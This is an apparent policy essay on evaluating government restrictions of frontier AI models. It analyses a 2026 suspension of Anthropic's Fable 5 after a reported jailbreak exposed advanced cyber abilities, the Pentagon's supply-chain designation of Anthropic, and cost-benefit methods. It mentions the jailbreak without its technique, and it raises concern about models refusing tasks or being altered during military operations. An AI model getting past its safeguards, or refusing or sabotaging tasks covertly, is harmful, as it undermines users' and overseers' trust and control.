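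Who would get the blame also mattered. A nuclear regulator who approves an unsafe plant may be responsible for a disaster, but few people will blame a regulator for a plant that was never built. The costs of strict encryption rules fell on large software companies, which complained loudly and had allies in Congress. Frontier developers are also well placed to complain about AI rules, while a start-up that can't get into the review has much less influence. Political pressure may therefore relax the rules for large developers first.

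The DNA and encryption rules changed after people outside the government tested the assumptions behind them. Researchers can't easily show that a threshold in a secret AI framework is too strict or too lenient, because they don't know what the threshold is. De Mooy suggests that the framework should expire or go back to Congress for renewal if officials repeatedly fail to report on the reviews. Supporters would then at least have to produce some evidence that the reviews are still needed.

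## What does selective enforcement do?

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some developers but not to others in a comparable position. When officials stop the most dangerous model on the market, other developers have a reason to make theirs safer, but when officials stop a model because they dislike its developer, the others mainly have a reason to avoid annoying officials.

### Four explanations for unequal treatment

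Enforcing rules unequally is often sensible, because no agency can check everyone. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of 100 developers a year, and a developer follows the rules only if its chance of a visit is at least 40%. If the inspectors choose at random from all 100, each developer has a 10% chance of a visit and none complies. If they announce that they will choose only from a particular group of 25, each developer in that group has a 40% chance and complies. Henrik Lando and Steven Shavell made this argument in *The advantage of focusing law enforcement effort* (2004). An agency that fills the group with the developers of the most dangerous models is setting priorities by risk.

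An agency may also be inconsistent because it lacks capacity. With only a few testers, it may examine one model closely, miss the next, and react to whichever flaws are reported. Favouritism means sparing a company because of its connections. Retaliation means singling out a company for something other than risk, usually for criticising the government or refusing to do what it wants.

| Explanation | Models left alone | Reasons given | Timing | After the developer complies |
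|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities by risk | Less dangerous ones | Specific and stable | Follows new evidence of danger | The restriction ends |
| Lack of capacity | Some equally dangerous ones, in no pattern | Thin or late | Follows whatever officials hear about | The restriction ends, perhaps slowly |
| Favouritism | Those of well-connected developers | Silent on why others escaped | No clear trigger | Connected developers still get better terms |
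| Retaliation | Those of developers that stayed quiet | Shifting, or about the company's attitude | Follows criticism or a refusal | The restriction stays, or new demands follow |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. If a company criticises the government every two weeks, any restriction will come within two weeks of a criticism. Officials may refuse to give reasons because their evidence is secret. They may also be responding to a real danger but act more harshly because of a grudge.

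### Deterrence, lobbying and competition

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and a suspension would cost the developer $1 billion. If officials set priorities by risk, the safeguard cuts the chance of suspension from 25% to 5%. This lowers the developer's expected loss by $200 million, twice what the safeguard costs. If officials instead choose targets by loyalty, the chance is 15% with or without the safeguard, so the developer saves nothing by buying it. These officials may suspend just as many models, but their suspensions don't deter developers from taking risks.

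The developer would have a reason to spend money on good relations instead of the safeguard. If good relations lowered its chance of a suspension from 15% to 5%, they would be worth up to $100 million, which is what the safeguard costs.

There is evidence that political connections matter when American officials have this kind of discretion. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and colleagues examined about 7,000 requests by listed companies for exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved roughly 15%. The approval rate was about four percentage points higher for companies that had given substantially more to Republican candidates, and about three points lower for those that had given more to Democrats. Companies that donate may also write better applications, but that wouldn't explain the lower rate for those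 that gave more to Democrats.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on the June 2 executive order, predicted that the same would happen with AI. It argues that large developers may prefer officials' discretion to a statute because they expect to influence those officials and can use "trusted partner" status to keep competitors out. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach agencies early to seek that status. The essay's account of small developers is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the first company to suffer was one of the largest. Size gives a developer access to officials, who may still dislike the company.

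A suspension also sends customers to rivals, so rivals have a reason to report flaws whether or not they are serious. These reports can be valuable, since few others have the skill to find the flaws. Officials can guard against abuse by trying the same prompts on the informant's own model. Amazon sells AI models, but it is a large investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to hurt Anthropic.

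### When hiding a flaw is cheaper than reporting it

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its own model. If it tells the government, there is a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost it $1 billion. If it hides the flaw, there is a 10% chance that officials will find out and impose a $1 billion penalty. The expected cost is $200 million for reporting and $100 million for hiding, so a developer that cares only about money will hide the flaw.

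| Change | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $100 million | Hide |
| Chance of suspension after a report falls to 5% | $50 million | $100 million | Report |
| A narrower suspension costs $400 million | $80 million | $100 million | Report |
| Chance of discovery rises to 30% | $200 million | $300 million | Report |
| Penalty for hiding rises to $3 billion | $200 million | $300 million | Report |

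If only one number changes, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding once the chance of suspension falls below 10%, the suspension costs less than $500 million, the chance of discovery passes 20%, or the penalty for hiding passes $2 billion. Smaller changes to several numbers can have the same effect. Hiding a flaw also exposes the developer to losses from an attack. A 5% chance of an attack that would cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers adds $150 million to the expected cost of hiding, which is enough to make reporting cheaper without changing the other numbers.

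The 20% chance of suspension may be an average across developers who face very different risks. Suppose a developer that officials like faces a 5% chance of suspension after reporting a flaw, and one they distrust faces 35%. Reporting has an expected cost of $50 million for the trusted developer, which will report its flaws, and $350 million for the distrusted one, which will keep quiet. Officials then learn little about flaws at the developer they worry about most, and they may take its silence as proof that they were right to distrust it.

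Raising the penalty for hiding flaws gives developers a reason not to look for them, since a developer can't be punished for hiding flaws it never found. A heavy penalty therefore works best when combined with a duty to test, or with outside testers who report directly to the government.

Aviation regulators instead made it less risky for pilots to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report them to NASA, which has no power over their licences. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. It makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and recent offenders. NASA has received about two million reports. Nobody knows how many crashes the reports prevented, but airlines and regulators learned of hazards they would otherwise have missed.

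The June suspension may discourage disclosure by outsiders, though it did not punish a developer for reporting its own flaw, since the report came from Amazon. A developer that has seen one tester's phone call lead to a suspension might let in fewer testers, or write contracts that limit whom they can tell. An investor that finds a flaw in a company it partly owns might also hesitate to report it.

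### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the military used the models. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most are undisputed.

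In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with data on Americans when they wrote surveillance law. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

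On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of military systems, or invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused on February 26.

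The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal decision, dated March 3, rested on a procurement law known as section 3252 and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of March 4, the official whose memo had justified the designation emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

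The designation's stated purpose was to prevent harm to military operations, so it was a safety-motivated restriction, even though the developer was the one insisting on safeguards. Developers that accepted fewer limits kept the Pentagon's business, which gives their competitors a reason to accept fewer too.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. Her order left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. Then, in April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. In explaining why, the judges weighed a "relatively contained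 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied section 3252. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after the president and Hegseth had announced their measures. The main technical concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on military systems. The memo also said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Meanwhile,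 other parts of the government had begun working with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

That view prevailed on September 25, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but the 2018 act also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the test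 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but answered that the Pentagon will need newer models and that Anthropic shapes each one's behavior through training. Lin had noted that the military and its cloud suppliers test every new version before using it. Whether Claude posed a risk therefore depends partly on whether those tests would catch a model that refuses certain tasks. They should easily find refusals in ordinary situations, but might miss those that appear only in rare battlefield conditions.

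The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to judge the president's and Hegseth's public attacks and a ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the military's supply chain. Refusing to buy from a company that rejects your terms is normal, but forbidding other companies to deal with it is much harder to explain as caution.

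Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the act was meant for deceptive and subversive conduct. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable because many software licences restrict what customers may do.

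Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

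The ruling may already affect what companies disclose. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public would know less about what the military asks of AI developers.

### What American law forbids

Four legal rules limit selective enforcement in the United States:

- Equal protection forbids officials to apply a neutral rule in a discriminatory way. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting all but one of about 80 others. A single company can also bring a claim, but it must show that officials deliberately treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational reason.
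- The First Amendment forbids punishment for protected speech. If a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a measure, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Judges then have to construct a counterfactual, much as an evaluator does.
- Fair notice means that people must be able to find out what the law requires before the government punishes them. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out penalties against two broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts.
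- Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored the evidence or treated similar cases differently without explaining why.

National security weakens all four. Judges know that they lack classified information and that nobody will hold them responsible for an attack, so they tend to accept officials' predictions of danger. Secret evidence may show that two companies weren't really comparable, or that officials would have acted whatever a company had said. Urgency can excuse a lack of notice. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim, because the order had a plausible security purpose, even though the president had earlier called for a ban on Muslims.

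The June export controls were even harder to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Lin's ruling shows that courts can still enforce those limits, but it came six months after the measures it struck down, and a frontier model can be out of date by then.

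### Was the June directive selective?

Commerce restricted only one company's models, so whether enforcement was selective depends on which other models were comparable. Several others could do what Amazon's prompts extracted from Fable 5, and by that measure the directive was plainly selective. But Fable 5 was the only model on general sale with Mythos-level abilities underneath its safeguards, so no other was comparable in what a more serious jailbreak could expose. Two weeks later, officials also held back an OpenAI model that worried them.

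The timing is also part of the case that this was a legitimate security action. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began in February, but the directive came three days after Fable 5's launch and one day after Amazon's warning, and a department other than the Pentagon issued it. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release to the public. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made promises about future models. If the administration had wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have kept Anthropic's best product offline until after the company's share sale.

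The argument that the directive was retaliatory starts with the administration's record. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech three months before the directive, although the D.C. Circuit saw no retaliation in the part it reviewed. The dispute was still unresolved on June 3, when the Pentagon refused to reconsider its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported the refusal a week before the directive. Commerce gave Anthropic no specific reasons in writing, officials' later accounts differed, and one complaint was about the company's attitude, its "lack of seriousness". OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order that covered every foreign customer because of a jailbreak whose results other models could match. In *AI Regulation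 Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation during the suspension, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

The contrast with OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials could ask OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because it had not been released, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale. OpenAI also agreed to the delay, while by the government's account Anthropic would not pause. Nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

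Retaliation is probably not the main explanation. The launch and Amazon's warning account for the timing better than the quarrel does, and the controls ended once Anthropic cooperated. Lack of capacity explains a lot of the rest. Officials had no published standard, no tested procedure for withdrawing a model, and a testing centre that was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. The quarrel may still have made them quicker to distrust Anthropic and slower to accept a partial fix.

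Some documents could change this judgement. If Commerce has a written assessment of Fable 5 from before June 12, as Kessler's testimony implies, it would strengthen the security case. Messages that discussed the lawsuits or Amodei's politics would strengthen the case for retaliation. It would also help to know whether officials tried Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 before they acted. A court could have ordered the government to hand over these records, but that became much less likely once Commerce withdrew the controls.

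The effects on other developers depend on what they believe happened as well as what did happen. A developer that thinks Anthropic suffered for its politics will stay quiet and hire lobbyists, even if the security concern was real. If the government had a good case, publishing a summary of the evidence would therefore have been useful to it.

### China's action against internet platforms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they stopped Ant Group, a payments company he controlled, from selling about $34 billion of shares in what would have been the world's largest listing. In April 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. That July it ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing service, days after Didi listed in New York, and banned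 companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit.

Regulators had real worries about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. They also later acted against companies that had not criticised anyone. Ma's speech may be a better explanation for why they started with him than for the whole campaign.

Investors in big platforms lost heavily, with Alibaba's American shares falling by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. Yet venture capitalists put a record $130.6 billion into Chinese start-ups in 2021, up from $86.7 billion in 2020, according to the data company Preqin. Someone who compared only those two totals would conclude that the campaign did no harm.

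Worldwide, however, venture investment roughly doubled in 2021. If Chinese investment had doubled too, it would have been about $43 billion higher. That is a rough upper estimate of the investment China lost to the campaign that year, because an American boom in technology shares drove much of the worldwide increase and China might not have matched it. Money also moved within China, from consumer apps to chips, biotechnology and other fields the government favoured.

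A more careful study, Ke Rong and colleagues' *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, compares start-ups in industries close to the big platforms with start-ups in other industries, before and after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. Venture investment and the founding of new companies fell in the industries close to the platforms. One likely reason is that Alibaba and its rival Tencent had been among the biggest investors in start-ups and the most likely buyers. A restriction aimed at large companies can therefore hurt small ones that depend on them. The study probably overstates the loss to China as a whole, because some of the money that left those industries may have gone to the comparison group.

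The most dramatic but least reliable figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in 2024, using the database IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Such databases often add a company only when it raises money or attracts attention, sometimes years after its founding, so their counts for the latest years are always too low. Investment did fall a long way after 2021, but the economy's prospects also worsened, with pandemic lockdowns, a property crash and new American limits on investing in Chinese technology. Nobody has convincingly separated the campaign's lasting effect from the effects of these other changes.

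### Crypto companies and the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said for years that most crypto tokens were securities, like shares, and that companies' obligations were clear under existing law. The companies asked for rules written for tokens, but the SEC mostly brought lawsuits instead. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 30 SEC enforcement actions over crypto in 2022 and 46 in 2023.

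Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had a complaint much like Anthropic's about Fable 5. The SEC reviewed its prospectus and let its shares start trading on Nasdaq in April 2021. Coinbase asked the SEC for clear rules in July 2022. In June 2023 the SEC sued it for running an unregistered exchange, a business Coinbase had described in the prospectus. The SEC replied that approving a prospectus means that a company has disclosed enough, not that its business is legal. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused to write rules. The next month, under a new president, the SEC dropped the lawsuit.

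Being open with the regulator didn't always help. The trading app Robinhood says it spent 16 months trying to register its crypto business before SEC staff ended the talks and later told it to expect a lawsuit. This is one company's account, and the SEC closed the case in 2025 without suing. But other companies heard the story, which would make any of them less eager to approach a regulator early.

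The short-run cost to investors is measurable. The event study *Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts* (Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, 2025) found that tokens the SEC named as securities lost about 5% of their value within three days and about 17% within a month. The three-day figure is more trustworthy because the one-month figure may include the effects of other news and of fear for the exchanges Binance and Coinbase. The SEC named many of these tokens in lawsuits against the two exchanges on consecutive days in June 2023.

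Evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. The investment firm Electric Capital found that the American share of the world's crypto developers fell from 38% in 2015 to 19% in 2024. Companies blamed the SEC, but much of the fall came before its enforcement peaked, and programmers in Asia were taking up crypto quickly anyway. The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 also scared away investors and led the SEC to bring more cases, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute losses caused by FTX to the SEC.

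Some of the enforcement was clearly worthwhile. In 2024 a jury found that Terraform Labs and its founder had deceived investors, who lost about $40 billion when the company's tokens collapsed. People know fraud is illegal without a special rule for tokens, so an evaluator should judge fraud cases separately from registration cases.

The industry also turned to politics. Fairshake, a campaign group funded mainly by crypto companies, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. In 2025, the SEC abandoned most of its registration cases, and Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The lawsuits resolved very few legal questions. In July 2023, two judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed within three weeks about whether selling tokens to the public through an exchange counts as selling securities,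 and the SEC dropped its appeal in one of those cases before a higher court ruled.

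## How can the effects be combined into one judgement?

A restriction can make attacks less likely, cost customers money and change how officials treat the next model, all at once. An evaluator who wants a single verdict has to put these effects on one scale. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the alternative: what would most likely have happened without the restriction.
2. List the effects, and note who gains or loses from each.
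3. Give each effect a central estimate and a range.
4. Change one assumption at a time to find out which of them changes the verdict.
5. Set a date for review, and write down in advance which results would count for or against the restriction.

### The June suspension, judged twice

Suppose that, without the June 2026 directive, Anthropic would have kept both models online and trained the same classifier by July 1. The voluntary review in the June 2 order was not yet an alternative, because agencies had until August to design it.

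A worried evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will use Fable 5 in an attack that does $20 billion of harm, while a sceptical evaluator puts the chance at 1%. Both think the suspension removed 15% of this chance, after accounting for attacks that defenders would have used the models to prevent, and that a third of the removed risk moved to other models. They also think the suspension made a later restriction ten percentage points more likely. The worried evaluator expects a later restriction to be worth $10 billion on average, while the sceptic expects it to do $5 billion of net damage.

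All the figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars, with ranges in brackets:

| Effect | Worried evaluator | Sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct safety | +600 (200 to 1,200) | +30 (10 to 60) |
| Delay | −300 (−600 to −100) | −300 (−600 to −100) |
| Investment | −100 (−400 to 0) | −100 (−400 to 0) |
| Displacement | −200 (−400 to −50) | −10 (−20 to 0) |
| Precedent | +1,000 (−1,000 to 3,000) | −500 (−2,000 to 0) |
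| Unequal treatment | −400 (−1,000 to 0) | −100 (−300 to 0) |
| Total | +600 | −980 |

An evaluator who is worried about attacks should give more weight to the harm from unequal treatment, because developers who fear officials may hide flaws, and hidden flaws do more damage if attacks are likely.

Published accounts of the jailbreak could support either column. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that model. Someone who could read Amazon's report and repeat its tests might settle much of this disagreement, but not what a later jailbreak would expose.

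### Which assumption changes the verdict?

The worried evaluator's total is positive only because of the precedent row. Without it, the total falls from +$600 million to −$400 million, so even someone who thinks a severe attack fairly likely would conclude that these three weeks were not worth their cost apart from the precedent they set. With it, the total is positive only if a later restriction is worth more than $4 billion on average.

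That row also accounts for most of the uncertainty. The worst ends of the worried evaluator's ranges add up to −$3.2 billion, and the best ends to about +$4.1 billion. These extremes are unlikely if the errors in different rows are unrelated, because some would cancel out. On that assumption, combining the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of about −$1.6 billion to +$2.7 billion. If the evaluator knew the precedent effect exactly, the range would shrink to between −$0.3 billion and +$1.4 billion. Finding out how the suspension affects later decisions would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of lost sales.

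The sceptic's verdict is harder to change, since even the best ends of all the ranges add up to slightly less than zero. If only the chance of an attack changed, it would have to rise from 1% to 50% for the suspension to break even. However, a sceptic who came to believe that attacks were likely would also expect more good from later restrictions, so the verdict would change well before 50%. Evaluators can find the important assumptions by changing one at a time, but should then change together any that rest on the same belief.

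The disputed phone calls of June 12 matter to only one of the two evaluators. If Anthropic would not have repaired the flaw voluntarily, as the government's account implies, the suspension might have removed 30% of the chance of an attack instead of 15%. That would add $400 million to the worried evaluator's total and $20 million to the sceptic's.

### Where the two evaluators agree

Both evaluators count unequal treatment as a loss. Published criteria that halved this loss would have been worth $200 million to the worried evaluator and $50 million to the sceptic. They would probably also set a better precedent, by making later restrictions easier to aim at dangerous models and easier to challenge when officials get one wrong. The two evaluators would still disagree about how strict the criteria should be.

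Anthropic's public position is compatible with this. In its June 12 statement, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In a later announcement, it asked for the same rules for every frontier developer. Publishing a list of the capabilities that trigger a review, as De Mooy proposes, would provide such criteria without revealing the secret tests.

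The two evaluators should also agree that defenders ought to keep their access during a suspension where possible. This matters more to the worried evaluator, who thinks attacks are likely, but it also reduces the harm from delay that concerns the sceptic.

### Counting each effect once

The rows of the table overlap, so it is easy to count a loss twice. Suppose that during a suspension, customers would have paid $200 million for use of a model that was worth $300 million to them. The developer loses the $200 million in sales and so spends $200 million less on its next model, an investment that would have been worth $240 million. Adding $300 million of lost use, $200 million of lost sales and $200 million of lost investment gives $700 million, which counts the same $200 million more than once.

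The true loss is $340 million, ignoring the cost of running the model. Customers lose $300 million of value but keep the $200 million they would have paid, so they are $100 million worse off, and the developer is $200 million worse off. The cut in investment adds only $40 million, because the chips and engineers that would have cost $200 million are available for other work.

Including a fall in a developer's share price can also lead to double counting, because the fall already reflects the sales that investors expect the developer to lose and their fear of another suspension. An evaluator can use the fall to check the rows for delay, investment and precedent, but should not add it to them. Sales that move to a competitor should not be added either, because they are a loss to one company and a gain to another. Losses from a later restriction, including those caused by delay, belong only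 in the precedent row.

### When is expected value enough?

The table uses expected value, which is a reasonable rule for losses that a society can recover from, especially if officials face many similar decisions and their mistakes tend to even out. A $20 billion cyberattack would be terrible, but a society could recover from it.

Expected value gives much less guidance about a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Suppose a suspension removes a thousandth of the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The suspension is worth $1 billion if the chance was one in ten, but only $1 million if it was one in 10,000. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of a loss falls slowly enough as its size grows, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the result depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

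Some people therefore defend a precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious threat even without proof that it is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of this principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too. Withdrawing a model might prevent an attack on a hospital, or it might stop the hospital from finding the flaw that lets an attacker in. But Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability is unknown, as long as officials consider the costs of the precaution and the new risks it creates.

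The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution more strongly in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), but only when the threat is realistic, nobody can have reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they give up to avoid it. Sunstein replies that precaution is hardly controversial when people have so little to lose. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that precaution forbids everything by requiring consistency, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out.

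These defences don't fit the June suspension well. Avoiding a catastrophe would justify three weeks without a model, but other models that stayed online could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. The directive's design also does poorly on Steel's test. If Mythos-level attacks were a catastrophic threat, taking Mythos 5 away from the people repairing critical software was also a catastrophic risk. Withdrawing only the public model would have passed this test more easily.

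A choice under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on probabilities, also depends on the decision rule. Suppose officials can leave a model alone, have the developer tighten its safeguards while the model stays online, or suspend it. Tightening costs $0.5 billion and would prevent $7 billion of a $20 billion attack. Suspension costs $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion. The table gives the outcomes in billions of dollars, and "regret" is the gap between an option and the best one available in the same circumstances:

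| Option | If no serious jailbreak exists | If one exists | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave online | 0 | −20 | 8 |
| Tighten safeguards | −0.5 | −13.5 | 1.5 |
| Suspend | −2 | −12 | 2 |

Maximizing expected value means leaving the model online if the chance of a serious jailbreak is below about 7%, tightening the safeguards between 7% and 50%, and suspending the model above 50%. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which means suspending the model even if the chance is one in a million. That is hard to defend for an ordinary cyberattack. Minimizing the largest regret leads to tighter safeguards and doesn't require agreement on a probability, but adding or removing an option can change the answer.

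The rules disagree less often when officials have a moderate option. In June, the two sides dispute whether they had one.

### What to measure, and when

The controls ended on June 30, 2026, so the natural review dates are the end of September 2026, the end of June 2027 and the end of June 2031.

| When | Indicator | Counts for the suspension | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Attacks unfamiliar to the developer, tried on the old and new safeguards | The new ones stop clearly more | The new ones stop only the reported technique |
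| Three months | Harmless coding requests blocked | Back near the level before June 12 | Still well above it |
| Three months | The government's reasons | A published summary with testable claims | Nothing published |
| One year | Time from the report of a jailbreak to its repair | Shorter than at developers with no restriction | No shorter |
| One year | Flaws that developers report to officials | Steady or rising, even from developers on bad terms with the government | Falling, especially from those developers |
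| One year | Former Fable 5 users who switch to models with weaker safeguards | No more than among similar customers | Clearly more |
| Five years | Later restrictions | Narrower, faster to resolve and with written reasons | Broad, unexplained or aimed at critics |
| Five years | New developers entering the frontier market | Similar to what the cost of computing power would predict | Fewer, with investors blaming unpredictable rules |

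The three-month date has passed. By then, the government had published no assessment of Fable 5 from before June 12, which counts against the suspension. Nobody had published a comparison of how the two sets of safeguards handle unfamiliar attacks, so there was no result for the most useful measure of safety.

Some of these indicators are ambiguous. A fall in reported flaws could mean that models have become safer, so testers would need to look for flaws independently at the same time. The five-year results will reflect elections, wars and other changes as well as the suspension. They are still worth collecting, because the worried evaluator's verdict depends on the precedent effect, which will hardly show up before five years have passed.

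Some evidence will disappear if nobody collects it early. According to its June 12 statement, Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. An evaluator who asks for records of attempted misuse a year later may find them gone, unless the company has saved anonymised totals.

### Designing a restriction that someone can evaluate

Greenstone (2009), in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, argues that governments usually study a rule before it takes effect, when they know least about it, and rarely look again. He proposes building evaluation into each rule. Governments would start on a small scale where possible, publish the data, and expand the rules that worked. An independent board could repeal rules that fail a cost-benefit test, and any rule it did not review by a fixed date would lapse.

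Published thresholds can help even when nobody can run an experiment. In the early 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency had money to clean up about 400 of 690 hazardous waste sites, so it scored each site's danger from 0 to 100 and chose those above 28.5. Sites just above and just below that score were about equally dangerous, so Greenstone and Justin Gallagher could estimate what the clean-ups were worth to local people by comparing house prices near the two groups of sites.

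There are too few frontier models for the same comparison, but many jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale to score them. If officials demanded an urgent repair above a certain score, researchers could compare jailbreaks just above and just below that score to find out whether the urgent repairs prevented misuse. A developer could also give a new classifier to a random half of its users for a few weeks. This would measure how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, although attackers could switch accounts to avoid the classifier.

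Greenstone's proposal is harder to apply to dangerous models. If a restriction lapses because a board is late, a model that really is dangerous could return to the market. In his own favourite example, the testing of new drugs, the burden of proof falls on the company instead of the regulator. One compromise is to let an emergency order lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials publish their reasons and an independent panel with access to the secret evidence agrees to extend it. Both evaluators could accept that, since the worried one still gets an immediate suspension.

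Officials also have to write down their reasons before the decision, or at least on the same day. If they write them months later, they know what happened next and can choose reasons that fit it. Researchers would need access to test results, records of blocked requests and the dates on which developers and officials learned of each flaw. Developers can remove customers' names and withhold the prompts that exploit the flaws.

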